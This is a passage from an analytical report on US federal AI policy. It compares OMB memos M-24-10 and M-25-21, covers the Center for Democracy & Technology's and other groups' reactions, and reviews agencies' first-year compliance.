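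The Department of Justice was the only agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer from outside government, a professor of computer science and public affairs. More than half of the officers had worked in technology outside government, but few had specialized in AI. One interviewee thought that the council of Chief AI Officers knew too little about AI.

By the same date, 42 agencies had published compliance plans and 13 had stated they had no AI covered by the memo. All 24 of the major agencies subject to the Chief Financial Officers Act had published plans, 19 of them on time. Six of the 11 other large independent agencies had published a plan or a statement. In total, 86% of these large agencies had responded, whereas only 5 of 40 agencies had published the plans required under a 2019 executive order on AI. This is an improvement, but the 86% leaves out smaller agencies. Counting subagencies with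 their parent departments, Wang and colleagues found that 64% had responded.

Of the 42 plans, 37 mentioned a body to govern AI, including 13 from agencies that did not have to set one up. Fewer explained how they would make their inventories reliable, which had been one of CDT's main concerns. Thirty-one described a process for collecting AI uses from across the agency, 23 explained how they would make the list complete, and 15 had a procedure for uses that might qualify for exclusion. Twenty-five agencies reported that they were writing internal guidance on generative AI, but only 9 explained how their safeguards worked. The Social Security Administration blocked general staff access to outside generative AI services, while the State Department required a person to review everything such tools produced.

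Two-thirds of the plans identified barriers to using AI responsibly. The Department of Commerce called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement, and about two-thirds of agencies had not specifically requested money for AI in their 2025 budgets. Givens had praised the memo for sparing agencies from having to solve such problems alone. Six months later, the Treasury, one of the largest agencies, was still unsure which of its systems the rules covered. It found federal guidance ambiguous about what counts as an AI system and complained that definitions had kept changing since M-24-10 came out.

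## How did CDT judge the memo's replacement and what followed?

CDT cautiously welcomed M-25-21 because it kept much of M-24-10. But CDT questioned whether agencies would follow the new rules, given how the administration was reportedly already using AI. A year later, CDT thought agencies' practice had fallen short of what was on paper.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI at the start of his second term. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) explains that the revocation did not address what agencies had done under the order, so M-24-10 stayed in force. On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". According to Friedler and Selbst, the order gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 to fit that policy. OMB's new director, Russell Vought, signed the replacement,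 M-25-21, on April 3, ten days after that deadline. OMB replaced its procurement memo at the same time.

The administration mainly complained about bureaucracy. In a White House release (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said agencies were falling behind in adopting AI, "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". In the same release, Lynne Parker of the White House science office said the memos would make agencies more efficient and support a competitive American AI market. According to a White House fact sheet quoted by IAPP, the policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration", but the text of M-25-21 changed less than that suggests.

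### The letters to OMB

On March 6, 2025, while OMB was revising the memo, two coalitions each sent Vought a letter, only one of which CDT signed.

That letter, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025), had 17 signatories, who asked only that OMB keep the AI use case inventories at their 2024 level of detail. To persuade the administration, they pointed out that Trump had started the inventories in his first term and that companies could use them to see what kinds of AI the government needed.

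The ACLU (2025) led the other letter, which 12 more groups signed. The groups wanted OMB to keep the inventories and the minimum practices, including notices to individuals and opt-outs, and argued that federal law mandated both. The Advancing American AI Act does require the inventories. The argument is less convincing for the practices, because the passage the groups quote from the AI in Government Act only requires OMB to identify best practices for dealing with discrimination and unintended consequences. Five groups signed both letters, so CDT's absence from the ACLU's letter does not show that it disagreed.

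On March 14, CDT asked for much of the same in *CDT Comments on AI Action Plan* (2025), which responded to a request for ideas on a national AI plan that Executive Order 14179 also called for. CDT wanted agencies to test AI for bias, keep their Chief AI Officers and governance boards, and consult affected groups. In high-risk settings, it wanted public notice and a chance to appeal. It also said prosecutors should tell defendants when AI had generated evidence or leads against them. It did not include opt-outs in its list of practices.

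Like the two coalitions, CDT based its argument on Trump's first-term orders, but it was blunter about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group associated with Elon Musk. CDT noted "with deep alarm" reports that DOGE was using AI to help decide on layoffs and spending cuts, while the public lacked basic information about how DOGE was using it or protecting sensitive data.

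### What OMB kept and what it cut

Vought's 2025 OMB memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), kept M-24-10's central rule that agencies must apply minimum practices to the riskiest AI or stop using it. It also kept the Chief AI Officers, the governance boards, the yearly inventories, and the exclusions for national security systems and intelligence agencies. The table compares the main provisions on risk.

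| Provision | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, with extra duties for the former | High-impact AI, with one set of duties |
| Listed uses | Presumed to count if AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome | Presumed to count only if AI is a principal basis for the decision |
| Removing a listed use | Only the Chief AI Officer could decide, after a risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate" official decides and notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |
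| Testing, monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Required | Required, in less detail |
| Bias | Compare performance across demographic groups, and stop using AI for decisions if unlawful discrimination cannot be mitigated | Record possible effects on civil rights and plans to reduce them, with no explicit comparison of groups |
| Public involvement | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate |
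| Notice of an adverse decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | No such duty |
| Human review and appeal | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | For all high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Opt-out | Where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilot programs, when possible |
| Waivers | Two grounds, yearly certification and a public summary | The same |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year | April 3, 2026, with no provision for extensions |

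Under M-25-21, the list of uses applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. Under M-24-10, AI put to a listed use was presumed to meet that test. A benefits agency could now avoid the presumption by saying that its fraud model only sorts files.

The list is also shorter. FedScoop reported in *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government* that it no longer includes protecting elections or copying a person's voice or likeness without consent. Friedler and Selbst note that a range of uses in education, such as detecting cheating, were also dropped. OMB also removed forecasting individuals' migration, most workplace surveillance, and the monitoring of public housing tenants, whose inclusion had been CDT's clearest success on the 2024 list. Any of these uses could still count as high-impact under the general definition, but an agency would have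 to decide that itself.

OMB removed the most specific duties on discrimination. An agency must still describe any information about protected groups in its data, where applicable, and its monitoring should look for violations of civil rights law, where feasible. But an agency can do both without checking whether its model makes more mistakes about one group than another. The new memo has about 9,700 words, compared with 14,700 in the old one. Friedler and Selbst acknowledge that some of the missing text may have been redundant once OMB merged the two categories. They still read the cuts as a deliberate move away from equity, because the administration has been hostile to the idea elsewhere.

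The loss of notice weakens a safeguard that OMB kept. If the fraud model leads an investigator to stop someone's payments, the agency must still offer human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, but M-25-21 does not require the agency to tell the claimant that AI was involved. Other laws may entitle the claimant to notice of the decision itself, though claimants can hardly argue that the model was wrong if they don't know about it.

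M-25-21 also exempts pilot programs from the minimum practices. Each pilot must be "of limited scale and duration", and the Chief AI Officer must certify it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB did not say how small or short a pilot has to be. Young had encouraged agencies to use pilots as a final stage of testing, but with strong safeguards.

M-25-21 weakened some rules but strengthened others. It gave people affected by safety-related AI a right to human review that M-24-10 had reserved for rights-impacting AI. The impact assessment must now compare the AI's expected benefits with "existing agency processes", cover its costs, and be signed by the official who accepts the risk. M-25-21 comes closer than M-24-10 did to the comparison with non-AI options that CDT requested in 2023.

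Brookings makes two errors in its account of Vought's memo. It dates the memo to April 15 and gives agencies until April 15, 2026, but the memo is dated April 3, 2025 and allows 365 days. Brookings also presents the public disclosure of waivers as new, although M-24-10 had already required it. The new deadline in effect gave agencies another 16 months.

### CDT's first reaction

Quinn Anex-Ries, a senior policy analyst at CDT, said in a statement quoted by FedScoop that "on paper" the revised guidance "maintains core AI governance requirements", including heightened safeguards for high-risk systems. He found it "encouraging" that OMB was telling agencies to address AI's risks, but said it remained to be seen how faithfully they would do so.

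Anex-Ries's main reason for doubt was DOGE. The memo included a promise to protect sensitive data, while DOGE was reportedly feeding such data into AI tools. He said in Washington Technology's *Industry awaits how OMB AI guidance on paper will be implemented in practice* that the "true test" would be how OMB worked with all agencies, "including DOGE", to carry out the requirements promptly and openly. FedScoop asked OMB how the guidance would apply to DOGE but did not get an immediate answer.

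Anex-Ries was more positive about the memo's design when he spoke to IAPP. He thought the similarities showed a growing consensus about how government should manage AI, and that agencies should refine their existing work rather than "throw everything out". He expected the single category to be "significantly easier" for agencies, which would have only one determination to make. Friedler and Selbst see a drawback in the single category. They argue that, together with the removal of notice and opt-outs, it moves the policy away from individual rights and toward general risk management.

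In the IAPP article, Dennis Hirsch, a law professor at Ohio State University, also said there was "more overlap than I expected", although "important things" had been left out. CDT's Anex-Ries expressed a different reservation, saying he saw a "clear tension" between the memos' goals and the reports about DOGE. None of these articles quotes him on the loss of notice, opt-outs or bias testing, although CDT had asked for notice and bias testing three weeks before Vought signed the memo.

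Anex-Ries soon criticized an agreement between the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to share tax information about people suspected of being in the country without documentation. M-25-21 presumes that AI used for risk assessments in immigration cases is high-impact. Anex-Ries told Axios that the memo's protections were "largely missing" from the agreement, which therefore appeared to be inconsistent with OMB's guidance.

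The agreement's one provision on AI required anyone using tax information for AI to disclose this to the IRS's safeguards office. A Treasury spokesperson defended the agreement as a secure process with a basis in statute. It was still uncertain whether DHS would use AI on the data, but Cody Venzke of the ACLU thought it probably would, because finding the right "John Smith" in tax records is difficult. M-25-21 gave the agencies a year to put its practices in place and does not require them to write those practices into data-sharing agreements. The omission Anex-Ries found was therefore worrying, but not a clear breach of the memo.

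### Other groups' verdicts

Brookings was the most favorable. It thought OMB had chosen to reinforce the earlier system rather than dismantle it, so agencies' spending on AI experts and oversight would not be wasted. Like CDT, it said the results would depend on implementation.

The ACLU also welcomed OMB's decision to keep testing, impact assessments, monitoring, appeals and human oversight. But it said OMB had removed "some key protections" for transparency and civil rights enforcement, particularly the notice of adverse decisions. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights was harsher. In *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, Wildgen called the memo strong in some areas but said its lack of explicit civil rights guidance "opens the door for faulty and harmful AI". She, too, pointed to DOGE.

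These groups largely agreed about what the memo contained. Brookings gave most weight to the institutions that survived, while the two civil rights groups focused on what people affected by a decision had lost. In his published comments, Anex-Ries was closer to Brookings on the text but to the civil rights groups on whether the administration would follow it.

### The first year of M-25-21

In April 2026, Anex-Ries reviewed the memo's first year in *One-Year Retrospective on the Federal Government's Implementation of Updated AI Guidance*. In an April 22 post summarizing the analysis, CDT (2026) wrote that agencies were adopting AI rapidly, but often with fewer resources, unclear requirements and ideological pressures. CDT described the result as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice".

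Reporting from the same month mostly supports that conclusion. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the April 3 deadline and checked the answers against their inventories.

The Department of Veterans Affairs reported the most progress. It filled in all nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four other uses or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or stopped every use that did not comply. The deadline evidently had some effect, though these are the agencies' own accounts and a completed field does not show that a test was any good.

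Other agencies had not finished meeting the requirements. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and the monitoring procedures were still in development. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency's only deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.

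The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had neither posted an updated inventory nor replied to FedScoop. This does not prove that they had ignored the safeguards, because OMB told agencies to document the practices within the year and be ready to report on them, not to publish that documentation by April 3. But agencies did have to publish their waivers and their decisions to exempt listed uses within the year, or state publicly that they had none.

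The silence matters most at DHS, whose high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by matching their biometrics against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited DHS's operations for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings did not accept this as an excuse because the department had known about the deadline for a year. Anex-Ries thought agencies had had even longer, since they had been working on similar practices since March 2024. He told FedScoop it was "pretty concerning" if some were still struggling to report progress.

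FedScoop's findings also give some support to CDT's complaint about unclear requirements. The General Services Administration published an inventory that did not sort its AI uses by risk, and the Department of Labor had only just begun to do so. The Federation of American Scientists found a related problem in procurement, where agencies and vendors struggled to tell when they should assess an AI system's risks. FedScoop did not examine the ideological pressures CDT mentioned, and it said little about resources apart from the shutdowns.

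In 2023, CDT feared that agencies would use waivers to avoid the safeguards, but FedScoop later found few in use. The one it described covered a Department of Energy document search tool, which did not need a waiver because the department did not consider it high-impact. Anex-Ries expected more waivers to appear and thought they would be worth watching. Agencies had also removed systems from the rules by deciding they were no longer high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for an AI records system, and Energy did it for two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Those decisions may well be right, since an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights or safety. But the agencies made them about systems they use themselves, and M-25-21 does not require outside approval.
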